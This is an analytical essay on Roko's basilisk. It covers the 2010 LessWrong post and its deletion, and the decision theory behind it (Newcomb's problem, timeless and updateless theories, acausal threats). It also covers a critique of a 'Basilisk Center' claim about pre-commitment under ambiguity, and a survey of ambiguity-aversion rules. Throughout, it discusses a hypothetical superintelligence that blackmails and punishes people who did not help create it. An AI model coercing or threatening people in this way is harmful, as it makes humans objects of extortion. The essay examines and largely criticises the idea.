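# The Basilisk Hypothesis and Whether Pre-Committing Out of Precaution Is Rational Under Ambiguity

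## The basilisk argument and the decision theory it uses

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI might punish people who knew it could come to exist and did nothing to bring it about. If so, people alive today seem to have a reason to help build it, even though it cannot act on the past. The name fits because the basilisk of European legend kills with a glance, and hearing this argument is supposed to be dangerous in itself. The AI would punish only people who had heard of the possibility. David Langford had already used the word in his 1988 short story "BLIT" for an image that kills whoever looks at it.

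The basilisk hypothesis holds that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist and did not contribute to creating it, and that this gives them a reason to contribute now. A stronger claim is that people are wise to commit to contributing in advance, as a precaution, even if they have no idea how probable such an AI is. Both claims rest on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices, and particularly on a part of it little known outside philosophy and AI research.

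### What Roko argued

Roko Mijic published the argument on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" followed a post from the previous day in which Roko complained that people who give a great deal to charity suffer socially, because friends find them odd and possible partners stay away. He was thinking of people who give to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He was then an intern at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which aimed to make sure the first superintelligence would be safe. Yudkowsky had proposed a goal for such a machine called "coherent extrapolated volition", which was roughly to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought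 more clearly. The punishing AI in Roko's argument had this goal and was supposed to be the good outcome.

Yudkowsky deleted the post, but RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors are critical of LessWrong, preserves its central paragraph in the article *Roko's basilisk*. According to the post, an AI that wants what humanity wants would want to exist as early as possible, since about 150,000 people die each day without it. Larger donations now would bring that date forward and make a catastrophe before then less likely, and people would give more if they expected to suffer for giving less. The AI may therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than all of their disposable income. The danger would be greatest for people who had thought about the threat itself, since it could influence them most, while people who had never thought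 about the matter would be safe because no threat could have influenced them.

Many of these donors would be dead by the time the AI existed. Roko supposed that it could simulate such a person and punish the simulation, which would frighten only someone who regards an accurate copy of himself as himself. He granted that this would be unjust, and thought it the sort of injustice a utilitarian would commit. He also offered a way out, the "trick" of the title. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If he has firmly resolved to donate the winnings, he has met the AI's demand for the price of a ticket.

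Roko meant the punishment as a reason not to build this kind of AI, but later accounts often reverse his argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Rob Bensinger, 2015) describes an exchange in the comments under the post, where a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to raise money. Roko answered that he was on the mob's side, and that the institute should replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that ruled out threats against people working to reduce the risk. Bensinger writes that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing against P because Q is unacceptable, and that readers took Roko to be arguing for Q.

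Retellings mostly keep the threat and drop the rest of the argument. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post that treats the idea as absurd, a benevolent AI threatens to clone people and torture the clones unless they build it. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asks what to do if an all-powerful AI is certain to arrive and might punish us for eternity. Neither mentions the donors or the objection to a particular design. The basilisk hypothesis comes more from these versions than from Roko's original post. It assumes that the AI is disposed to punish and is about what a single person should do in response.

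Most readers on LessWrong did not accept the argument. Bensinger reports that commenters promptly rejected its main points, and a common objection was that an AI, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. The RationalWiki article gives more weight to the exceptions. Some commenters complained that reading the post had raised their risk, and some people suffered real distress over ideas of this kind even though they thought the ideas were probably silly. These accounts are compatible, but neither gives a count. About the only evidence on the numbers is that Roko mentioned one person at the institute who had had terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote of psychological damage to "at least some readers".

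### The deletion and the ban

Within four hours, Yudkowsky had left an angry comment calling Roko an idiot and then removed the post and the whole discussion under it. He wrote in the comment that he was removing the post because it gave people nightmares, and because a superintelligence could have a motive to carry out blackmail only if people thought about such blackmail in enough detail. He doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. He then banned the topic from the site, a ban that lasted about five years. Roko left and deleted everything he had written there. One user protested by threatening that each time a moderator removed a post, he or she would do some small thing to make a global catastrophe more likely.

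Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had never believed an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would torture anyone. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would harm anyone who thought it (an "information hazard"), immediately posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also feared that an unknown variant of the argument might work where Roko's had failed, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because no variant would benefit readers. He conceded that shouting had been foolish and that he should have said plainly that he thought Roko was wrong.

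The later account is consistent with the 2010 comment, which already expressed doubt that anyone could think about such an agent in enough detail. But people who saw only the capital letters and the deletion could easily conclude that the site's founder thought the basilisk was real, and many did. Slate ran an article in July 2014 titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and later that year the webcomic xkcd made a joke about the basilisk. In *Todays xkcd*, the LessWrong thread about that comic, users pointed out that a search for the basilisk led first to RationalWiki and that the first page of results held nothing from Yudkowsky. One of them explained that a ban on discussion removes accurate accounts and so makes inaccurate ones easier to find. Bensinger, who announced in 2015 that the ban was over, says much the same and blames the site's moderation for a good part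 of the mythology. Scholars were affected too. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2018) cited RationalWiki's copy of the original post.

### Expected utility

The usual starting point for choice under uncertainty is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good or bad the outcome is for that agent. To evaluate an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the option, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that protection against some accident costs 10 units, and that the accident has a probability of 1 in 100 and would cost 500:

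- Buy protection: −10
- Do without: 0.01 × (−500) + 0.99 × 0 = −5

Going without the protection has the higher expected utility. If the accident would instead cause a loss of 5,000, going without has an expected utility of −50 and the protection is worth buying, even though the accident is no more likely. A large enough loss can outweigh any fixed low probability, and much of the basilisk argument's force comes from this.

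The rule uses the probability of each outcome given an option, but decision theorists disagree about what "given" should mean. The disagreement makes no difference in everyday cases, but it makes a large one when somebody has predicted the choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of a player. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the player arrived, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that she would take that box alone, and left it empty if it foresaw that she would take both. The payoffs are these:

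| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should weigh only the effects of its act. The player's act cannot change what is in the box. If q is her probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so a causal decision theorist takes both and nearly always gets only $1,000.

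On evidential decision theory, an agent should judge each option by how good the news of having chosen it would be. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is evidence that the million is not there, and its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

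Neither theory is generally accepted, though more decision theorists favor the causal one. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, cites Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem as apparent evidence that neither theory is ideal. In Solomon's problem, a king is tempted to commit an injustice. Unjust acts do not cause revolts, but kings who lack charisma tend both to act unjustly and to lose their thrones. Under the evidential theory, he should abstain, because giving in would be evidence that he lacks charisma. But abstaining would not make him more charismatic or his throne more secure, and most people think he would be giving up something he wants for nothing.

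*Newcomb's Paradox* (2012), a blog post defending taking both boxes, shows what is odd about the causal answer. It argues that a man who wanted the million should have spent years publishing essays about how he would take only one box, and then taken both once the money was in place. If nothing can fool the predictor, the post argues, the answer was settled long ago and it makes no sense to speak of choosing. The theories that Roko borrowed from start from this point, but treat the settled answer as the thing one chooses.

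### Choosing an output or a policy

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. It starts from the idea that a good predictor must have run something equivalent to the player's own reasoning, in a simulation or by some shortcut. The same procedure therefore runs in both the predictor's model and the player's head, and it gives the same answer each time. The player should treat her decision as fixing the output of that procedure wherever it runs. If the output is "one box", the predictor's model also produced "one box" and the million is there, so she takes one box. In Solomon's problem, by contrast, nobody has modelled the king's reasoning. His charisma does not depend on the output of his decision procedure, so he can do as he likes.

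The cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory goes further and has the agent choose a policy, a rule set in advance for what to do in each situation. The difference shows in an example called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays a person $10,000 if it predicts that she would hand over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks her for the $100. If the coin lands tails, an agent that takes this news into account before looking for the best act keeps its money, because it can no longer gain anything by paying. An agent that evaluates whole policies as if the coin had not yet been tossed pays, because "pay on tails" is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while "never pay" is worth nothing. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not change its choice of policy in response to the news.

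Functional decision theory, a later formulation by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, unifies these ideas by having an agent ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best result. Writers often call all of these theories logical decision theories because they consider logical connections between agents (two agents running the same procedure must reach the same answer) as well as causal ones. None of them is mathematically complete. The RationalWiki article points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on the timeless theory puts off the formal statement of the algorithm, and Dai's theory also has gaps, including the lack of a general account of how two such agents bargain with or threaten each other. The basilisk argument therefore relies on what agents of this kind would do in a case that nobody has fully worked out.

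### Pre-commitment

Pre-commitment means binding oneself now to a later action or policy, so as not to reconsider when the time comes. Even a causal decision theorist can benefit from it. If she hears about Newcomb's game before the predictor has examined her, signing a binding contract to take only one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If the predictor is perfect, the contract raises her payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for it. Once the predictor has decided whether to fill the box, the contract is worthless to her. An agent that chooses policies needs no contract, because it already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to.

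Discussions of the basilisk involve two separate commitments, the person's to contribute or to refuse and the AI's to punish. Roko describes the AI as having "precommitted", which is odd because a machine that nobody has built cannot have committed to anything. He presumably meant that its program would settle on a policy of punishing people, as an updateless agent settles on paying after tails, whether or not the punishment still does any good by the time it falls due.

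### Trade and threats between agents that never meet

The prisoner's dilemma shows how two agents might cooperate without any contact. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $15, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get $1 each.

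Now suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first, in another room. The two will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her move does not cause her copy's move. A player who follows a logical decision theory cooperates, because she treats her choice as setting the output of a procedure that runs in both rooms. In Yudkowsky's version, players who are not perfect copies also cooperate if both reason in the timeless way, each knows this about the other, and each knows that the other knows it. This condition is demanding, but it doesn't depend on distance or date, so the two could live centuries apart.

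Acausal trade extends the idea to bargains. "Acausal" describes influence that works through agents predicting each other or reasoning similarly, rather than through cause and effect. If two agents can model each other accurately, each can do something the other values because it expects the other to reciprocate, without any communication between them.

Roko saw that the same reasoning seems to allow threats. Suppose an earlier agent, Alice, has the complete program for a later agent, Bob, who does not exist yet, and she is certain that someone will one day run it. The program has Bob check whether Alice left him a large sum of money. If she did, he will do things she likes, and if she did not, he will do things she dislikes. If leaving the money lowers her utility by 10 units and Bob's retaliation would lower it by 100, she leaves the money, so Bob's threat works on her before he exists.

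All the causes here run forwards in time. Alice reads the program, which leads her to set the money aside for Bob. But a dependence seems to run backwards: if Bob had been a different sort of agent, Alice would have read a different program and kept her money.

Whether the threat is credible therefore depends on Bob's decision theory. If he is a causal decision theorist, the money is either there or not when he starts running, and punishing Alice would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see this in his program, so she ignores the threat. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can regard Alice's accurate model of him as another place where his own procedure runs, like the copy in the other room. If his procedure returns "punish those who refuse", it returned the same thing in Alice's head years earlier, when it could still earn him the money. A policy of punishing may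 therefore benefit Bob even though the act itself never does, provided that Alice is the kind of agent who gives in.

In Roko's version of this case, the benevolent AI takes Bob's place, a donor takes Alice's, and donations to the Singularity Institute replace the money. Alice knew Bob's program line by line and was certain that he would exist, and no donor has either advantage. If Bob will exist only with probability p and his threat is unchanged, refusing costs Alice 100 × p on average and paying still costs 10, so she should pay if p is greater than 1 in 10. Some months after the post, in a comment that RationalWiki reproduces, Roko put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. At that probability, a donor should contribute if the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the cost of contributing. Torture by a superintelligence would be far worse than that, so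 by this arithmetic the donor should contribute, provided that she has grounds for using 1 in 500, or any other single number, as the probability.

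## What the claim about ambiguity says, and what it leaves unstated

Probably nobody has grounds for assigning a single probability to a punisher, a future agent that harms those who refused to contribute. No superintelligence has ever existed, so there is no record of how often such agents punish people. Two careful people could put the chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion without either making an obvious mistake. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, which means that the evidence does not fix one probability for each possibility. They often represent it with an ambiguity set, which contains every probability distribution that the decision-maker treats as possible. If she thinks the chance of a punisher lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 10, her set contains a distribution for each value in that range.

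The claim that the basilisk argument survives this uncertainty comes from the website of the Basilisk Center, which describes itself as a research and educational organization founded in 2024. The Center's *Research Programs* page describes "Acausal Trade Under Knightian Uncertainty", a project led by Marcus Chen and James Thorne. The project aims to extend models of acausal trade to agents who do not know what a future superintelligence will be like or when it will arrive, and who disagree about the probabilities. According to the description, a companion paper applies the model to the basilisk and shows that "precautionary pre-commitment is rational under a broad class of ambiguity sets". The page gives no title, theorem or link for this paper.

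### What can be traced

The same page lists six papers from 2024 and 2025, also without links. The closest in subject is Working Paper No. 003 (2025), "Acausal Trade Under Radical Uncertainty". Web searches for that title and for the claim's wording did not find the text of either paper. According to the Basilisk Center's *About the Center* page, an informal network of "aligned scholars" reviews all working papers, and the Center then publishes them on its website and in preprint archives. The papers may exist as private drafts, but outsiders have no proof to check.

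The people are hard to trace too. The Center presents Chen as a former professor of philosophy of mind at Oxford, and its Distinguished Fellow, Amara Osei, as a former director at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Web searches turn up nobody who fits either description. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists a former director of strategic research among its alumni, but it doesn't list Osei as either staff or alumni. Such lists can be incomplete, so Osei's absence is evidence against the description but doesn't disprove it.

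The reading list on the Basilisk Center's *The Basilisk Hypothesis* page includes a paper that would matter a great deal here, "Roko's Basilisk: A Formalisation". The Center lists it as a 2015 working paper by S. Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford that has since closed. Searches for it find nothing. Stuart Armstrong did write on neighboring subjects at the institute. Its technical reports include his 2017 paper on making decisions when unsure who or where one is, and its *Archived Papers* include a 2013 paper on AI systems that only answer questions. Other items on the reading list are certainly real, such as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which the Center credits to Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

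Some of the site's dates are wrong or inconsistent. It dates the LessWrong ban to 2012, two years after it happened. Its research page places the first symposium in 2023, before the Center existed, but its account of the pledge places that symposium in the spring of 2024.

The site also includes an invitation to sign a pledge to contribute to the development of superintelligence, and on its *Support Our Work* page the Basilisk Center requests donations in Bitcoin and Ethereum for stipends, publications and symposia. These requests do not affect whether the claim about ambiguity is true, but they do mean that the claim has no authority behind it beyond a single sentence, and anyone assessing it has to reconstruct the argument.

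### What a theorem would have to specify

Economists have proved results of roughly this form about other subjects. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, considered a social planner who maximizes expected utility but disregards any act whose consequences are scientifically ambiguous. They showed that this way of planning is suboptimal "for a wide class of preferences" of the representative agent, a stand-in for the public. They specified both what the class contains (preferences) and the planner's mistake. The claim about the basilisk needs to be equally specific about six things: the options, the possible states of the world, the payoffs, the ambiguity set, the decision rule, and what the "broad class" ranges over.

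The options include contributing, refusing, and binding oneself now to either course. The states are harder to specify. A minimal list has one state in which no punisher ever exists and one in which a punisher does, but the result may change if the list also includes agents that punish contributors. The standard theory of ambiguity also assumes that the decision-maker's choice does not influence which state obtains. The basilisk argument requires a punisher whose policy depends on what it predicts people will do, so a theorem would have to specify how the probabilities respond to the choice, and causal and logical decision theorists will disagree about that.

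The claim also depends on the payoffs, and it is only interesting if the penalty for refusing is finite. The Basilisk Center, however, calls the expected value of contributing and the expected cost of inaction both "potentially infinite". If the penalty were infinite, any probability above zero would make the expected loss from refusing infinite. The size of the probabilities would then be irrelevant, and a theorem about broad classes of ambiguity sets would add very little.

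Which decision rule a person uses can change what she should do. Suppose contributing means a loss of 10 units but protects her completely from a punisher, who would otherwise impose a loss of 1,000. If the chance of a punisher is anywhere from zero to 1 in 10, refusing has an expected loss of between 0 and 100. Under maxmin expected utility, a common rule, she chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, so she contributes. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019) use a stricter standard in their work on games, where a rational player chooses a strategy that is best under every belief in the set. Refusing is best if the chance is zero and contributing is best if it is 1 in 10, so neither option meets this standard and she gets no recommendation from it.

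*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the max-min approach to a decision-maker who has a set of explicit models but suspects that all of them are only approximations. Anyone modeling a superintelligence is surely in that position, so whoever states a theorem about the basilisk should say whether it allows for this suspicion.

A "broad class" of ambiguity sets could still exclude the sets that sensible people might hold, and a useful result would have to cover those. With the payoffs above, maxmin favors contributing for every ambiguity set that allows the chance of a punisher to exceed 1 in 100. Infinitely many sets meet this condition, so the class is broad in one sense, but the theorem would not apply to a person who is confident that the chance is below 1 in a million.

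### Committing to contribute or committing to refuse

"Precautionary pre-commitment" could describe either of two opposite policies. Under one, a person binds herself to contribute as insurance against a punisher. The Basilisk Center's *The Pledge of Contribution* suggests this reading. Signatories acknowledge that they know of the hypothesis, commit to contributing to the "safe and ethical development" of superintelligence as far as they are able, and join a community of other signatories. The Center presents the signed pledge as a timestamped record that could one day serve as evidence of good faith.

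The pledge, however, is not binding. It has no legal force and requires no money, and signatories can withdraw by email at any time. Even making the hypothesis part of one's own thinking counts as a contribution. The contract in Newcomb's problem was worth having because the player could not go back on it, and a predictor good enough to carry out the basilisk's threat would know that signatories can back out of the pledge. Even if someone proved that binding oneself to contribute is rational, it would not follow that signing the pledge is rational.

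A person might instead commit in advance to refusing. Yudkowsky recommended this in an angry 2010 comment, writing that people should engage in all positive acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". The LessWrong wiki article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, adds that he thought a well-designed Alice would commit in advance to resisting Bob's threats while still accepting bargains that benefit both sides. This is also a precaution, because an agent has less reason to make a threat it foresees will fail. A LessWrong post, *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal...*, describes such a commitment as a common reason for dismissing the basilisk, though the poster doubts that it settles the matter.

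A proof that one of these policies is uniquely rational for a given ambiguity set would also show that the other is not rational for that set. The Center's sentence could refer to either policy, but the Center's pledge makes it much more likely that the sentence means the commitment to contribute.

### What the punisher wants

It is also unclear what contributing would involve. Roko's AI demanded all of a person's disposable income for reducing existential risk. The Center refers to safe development and specifies no amount. Popular versions usually leave out safety. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the basilisk spares those who work to bring it about "as fast as possible". Kwiatkowski's conference paper *Punished by the Future*, which treats the basilisk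 as a kind of folk theology, describes an AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

These demands can conflict. Here is how three people would fare under them:

| What the person does | Roko's demand | The Center's demand | "As fast as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all her spare income to preventing pandemics that could cause extinction | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gives a tenth of her income to safety research that delays AI | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
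| Speeds up AI and ignores safety | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

Someone who wants to take precautions therefore has to know which punisher to guard against. The contribution demanded also varies, from everything a person can spare to an email address on a form. A theorem could fix one demand by assumption, but the Center's project sets out to cover uncertainty about what future superintelligences will be like, which includes uncertainty about what they will demand.

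### The argument in premises

The claim becomes testable once its assumptions are explicit. On the reading where the person binds herself to contribute, the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. **A punisher is possible.** At least one distribution in the ambiguity set gives it a probability above zero, and the probability has to be high enough for the payoffs in question. "For which ambiguity sets does contributing come out ahead?" works out how high.
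2. **A punisher would have reason to punish.** It would carry out the penalty, or follow a policy of doing so, even though the people it punishes can no longer help to create it. See "Would a future agent punish, and should one commit to refusing?"
3. **The penalty dwarfs the cost of contributing.** Even a small chance of it outweighs whatever the person gives up. "Opposite punishers, tiny probabilities and vast penalties" examines how much weight an argument can put on this.
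4. **No comparable danger attends contributing.** In particular, no agent that punishes contributors deserves the same attention. The same section tests this premise, on which the Center's reply to the comparison with Pascal's wager depends.
5. **Under ambiguity, one should guard against the worst case.** Maxmin expected utility is the usual way of making this exact. "Ambiguity sets and the rules for choosing with them" compares it with other rules.
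6. **Binding oneself now is better than deciding later.** Without this premise the argument supports contributing at most, and gives no reason for a commitment. See "Commit now or decide later?"

The conclusion is that binding oneself now to contribute is rational. "Rational" here means that the commitment serves the person's aims given what she believes, so a commitment could be rational and still morally wrong. The section "Ethical objections to acting on the argument" covers that possibility.

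The Basilisk Center says that it takes no position on whether acausal trade is coherent or whether the expected value calculations are sound. The second premise depends on something very like acausal trade, and the third is about expected value. The companion paper must at least assume both premises, so its result can be no more secure than they are.

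## Ambiguity sets and the rules for choosing with them

Economists have argued for decades over whether to guard against the worst case under ambiguity, mostly using examples far simpler than a superintelligence. The best-known example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by betting on the color of one ball drawn from the urn. EconPort, an economics teaching site with software for running the experiment, uses these numbers.

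A bet on red involves risk, because the chance of winning is known to be 1/3, while a bet on black involves ambiguity, because the chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The person first chooses between these two bets, then between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow.

| Bet | Winning balls | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
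| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. If the three colors have probabilities r, b and y, the first preference implies that r > b, while the second implies that b + y > r + y, and so b > r. A dislike of risk can't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who wants the money should take the bet more likely to win.

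The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if she were maximizing expected utility with one probability distribution. Under the sure-thing principle, a person comparing two options should ignore any state of the world in which they have the same outcome. In the first pair of bets a yellow ball pays nothing either way, and in the second it pays $100 either way. Ignoring yellow turns both pairs into a choice between red and black, so a person who picks red the first time should pick "red or yellow" the second time. Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms in such cases nor wish to. He thought that they chose deliberately and that a simple rule could describe their behavior.

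Maxmin expected utility is such a rule. A person who follows it chooses the bet with the best worst case. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red. The lowest chance is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so she bets on "black or yellow".

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin its standard form in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Let f and g be two options, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Let C be the ambiguity set, and let E_P[u(f)] be the expected utility of f according to a distribution P in C. The person finds f at least as good as g exactly when

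min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)],

where each minimum is over all P in C. The set has to be closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. If it has only one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference, most of them shared with expected utility. The standard independence axiom requires a person who prefers f to g to also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this axiom to apply only when h pays the same in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one.

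The urn shows why someone might accept this change. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have lowest expected winnings of $0. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between them, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3 and her expected winnings are $33.33 however many black balls there are, because each bet does well where the other does badly. Under independence she could not value the coin toss more than either bet, but under uncertainty aversion she can. Mixing in a constant payment doesn't protect her in this way, because it raises or lowers the worst case of both options equally.

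A person's preferences determine C uniquely if they satisfy the axioms and she isn't indifferent between all options. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that a large set may mean that she has little information or that she is very cautious, so C may not reflect only her beliefs. Someone assessing the basilisk argument should therefore settle on a set from the evidence before applying a rule to it. Otherwise she may count her caution twice, once in the set and once in the rule.

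### Building an ambiguity set

**Probability intervals** are the simplest method. The person gives each event a lowest and a highest probability, and C contains every distribution within those limits. In the urn, the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3 and add up to 2/3. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any member of C gives it, and its lower probability is the lowest. Black has an upper probability of 2/3 and a lower probability of 0.

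**Epsilon-contamination** starts with a base distribution P₀, the person's best guess, and allows for a chance ε that it is worthless:

C = {(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q is any distribution at all}.

Suppose that P₀ gives each of the three colors a probability of 1/3, and that ε is 0.1. The probability of each color then lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Under maxmin, an option is worth (1 − ε) times its expected utility according to P₀, plus ε times the utility of its worst possible outcome. If the person thinks a green ball is conceivable, though P₀ gives it no chance, its upper probability is still 0.1. A punisher's upper probability in this kind of set is therefore at least ε, even if P₀ gives it a probability of zero.

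The set can also contain every distribution P within a chosen **distance from a base distribution** P₀. The result depends heavily on the distance measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a limit of 0.1, the green ball again has an upper probability of 0.1. Relative entropy, another common measure, is infinite if P gives a positive probability to an event with probability zero under P₀, so the green ball's probability stays at zero for any finite limit.

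**The set of all distributions** represents complete ignorance. Under maxmin, only the worst possible outcome of each option then matters, so a barely conceivable loss counts as much as a nearly certain one. A person with this set can't use the fact that 30 balls are red, so she values bets on red and on black equally.

Few people know so little about a question that they can't rule out any probability distribution. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, distinguishes the distributions that the data leave open from those that a person seriously considers. Hunches and common sense usually rule out many distributions that the data don't, so the second set is normally much smaller. By that standard, the lack of any record of superintelligences doesn't by itself justify using the set of all distributions.

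### Rival rules

Two people could agree on an ambiguity set and still choose differently. Suppose a person can take either $30 in cash or a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black, and that utility equals dollars over these amounts. The ticket's expected value is between $0 and $66.67. Under maxmin the ticket is worth $0, so the person takes the cash.

**Alpha-maxmin** averages the worst and best cases, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst:

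V(f) = α min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) max E_P[u(f)].

The ticket is worth (1 − α) × $66.67, which is more than $30 if α is below 0.55. Maxmin is the case where α is 1.

This rule makes it even harder to infer a person's beliefs from her choices. Nehring cites Marciano Siniscalchi's result that someone who applies maxmin to one set often chooses exactly like someone who applies alpha-maxmin to a larger one. For example, if only one event is uncertain, a maxmin chooser who puts its chance between 0.1 and 0.3 behaves exactly like an alpha-maxmin chooser who puts it between 0 and 0.4 and whose α is 3/4.

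**Smooth ambiguity** gives each distribution P in the set a weight μ(P), and the weights add up to 1:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)]).

The function φ flattens out as expected utility rises, so a bad distribution lowers the total by more than an equally good one raises it. Suppose the person thinks the urn has either no black balls or 60, gives each possibility a weight of 1/2, and uses the square root for φ. The ticket then scores ½√0 + ½√66.67, or about 4.1, and the cash scores √30, or about 5.5. She takes the cash, although the ticket is worth $33.33 on average. If φ were a straight line, she would take the ticket. The more sharply φ bends, the closer her choices come to maxmin. But the rule requires one set of weights over the distributions, and a person with no grounds for choosing a single probability may have no grounds for choosing these weights either.

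**Variational preferences** allow every distribution but add a penalty c(P) for implausible ones:

V(f) = min {E_P[u(f)] + c(P)}.

The minimum is over all distributions, but a large penalty stops an unlikely one from determining the result. Suppose the penalty is k times the squared difference between P's probability for black and 1/3. If k is 500, the ticket is worth $28.33, so the person takes the cash. If k is 1,000, it is worth $30.83, so she takes the ticket. Bariletto and colleagues note that a penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives maxmin again.

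**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one available. A person's regret is the amount by which her option falls short, and she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

R(f) = max (max E_P[u(g)] − E_P[u(f)]).

The inner maximum is over the available options g, and the outer one is over the distributions in C. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, define regret over states of the world instead of distributions, which leads to the same choices here. She could miss out on as much as $36.67 with the cash, if all 60 balls were black, but at most $30 with the ticket, if none were, so she takes the ticket. Now suppose she is also offered a ticket that pays $100 on yellow, and she has to pick one option without tossing a coin. The black ticket's largest regret rises to $66.67, because all 60 balls might be yellow, while the cash stays at $36.67. She now takes the cash,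 so adding a ticket she doesn't want has changed her choice between the other two options.

**Bewley's rule**, named after the economist Truman Bewley, has the person leave her current position g for f only if

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

She changes course only if the change is better under every distribution. She keeps the cash if she already holds it, because the urn may have no black balls, and keeps the ticket if she holds that instead, because all 60 may be black. The rule satisfies independence but not completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options.

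Bewley's rule often gives no ranking. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose a less demanding test, under which f is better than g if f's worst case and best case are both at least as good as g's, and at least one of them is strictly better. By this test, a ticket that pays $100 on black beats a ticket that pays $90 on yellow, since both are worth $0 at worst and the first is worth more at best. Bewley's rule doesn't rank these two tickets, because the yellow one is better if there are no black balls. Neither test ranks the $30 against the black ticket.

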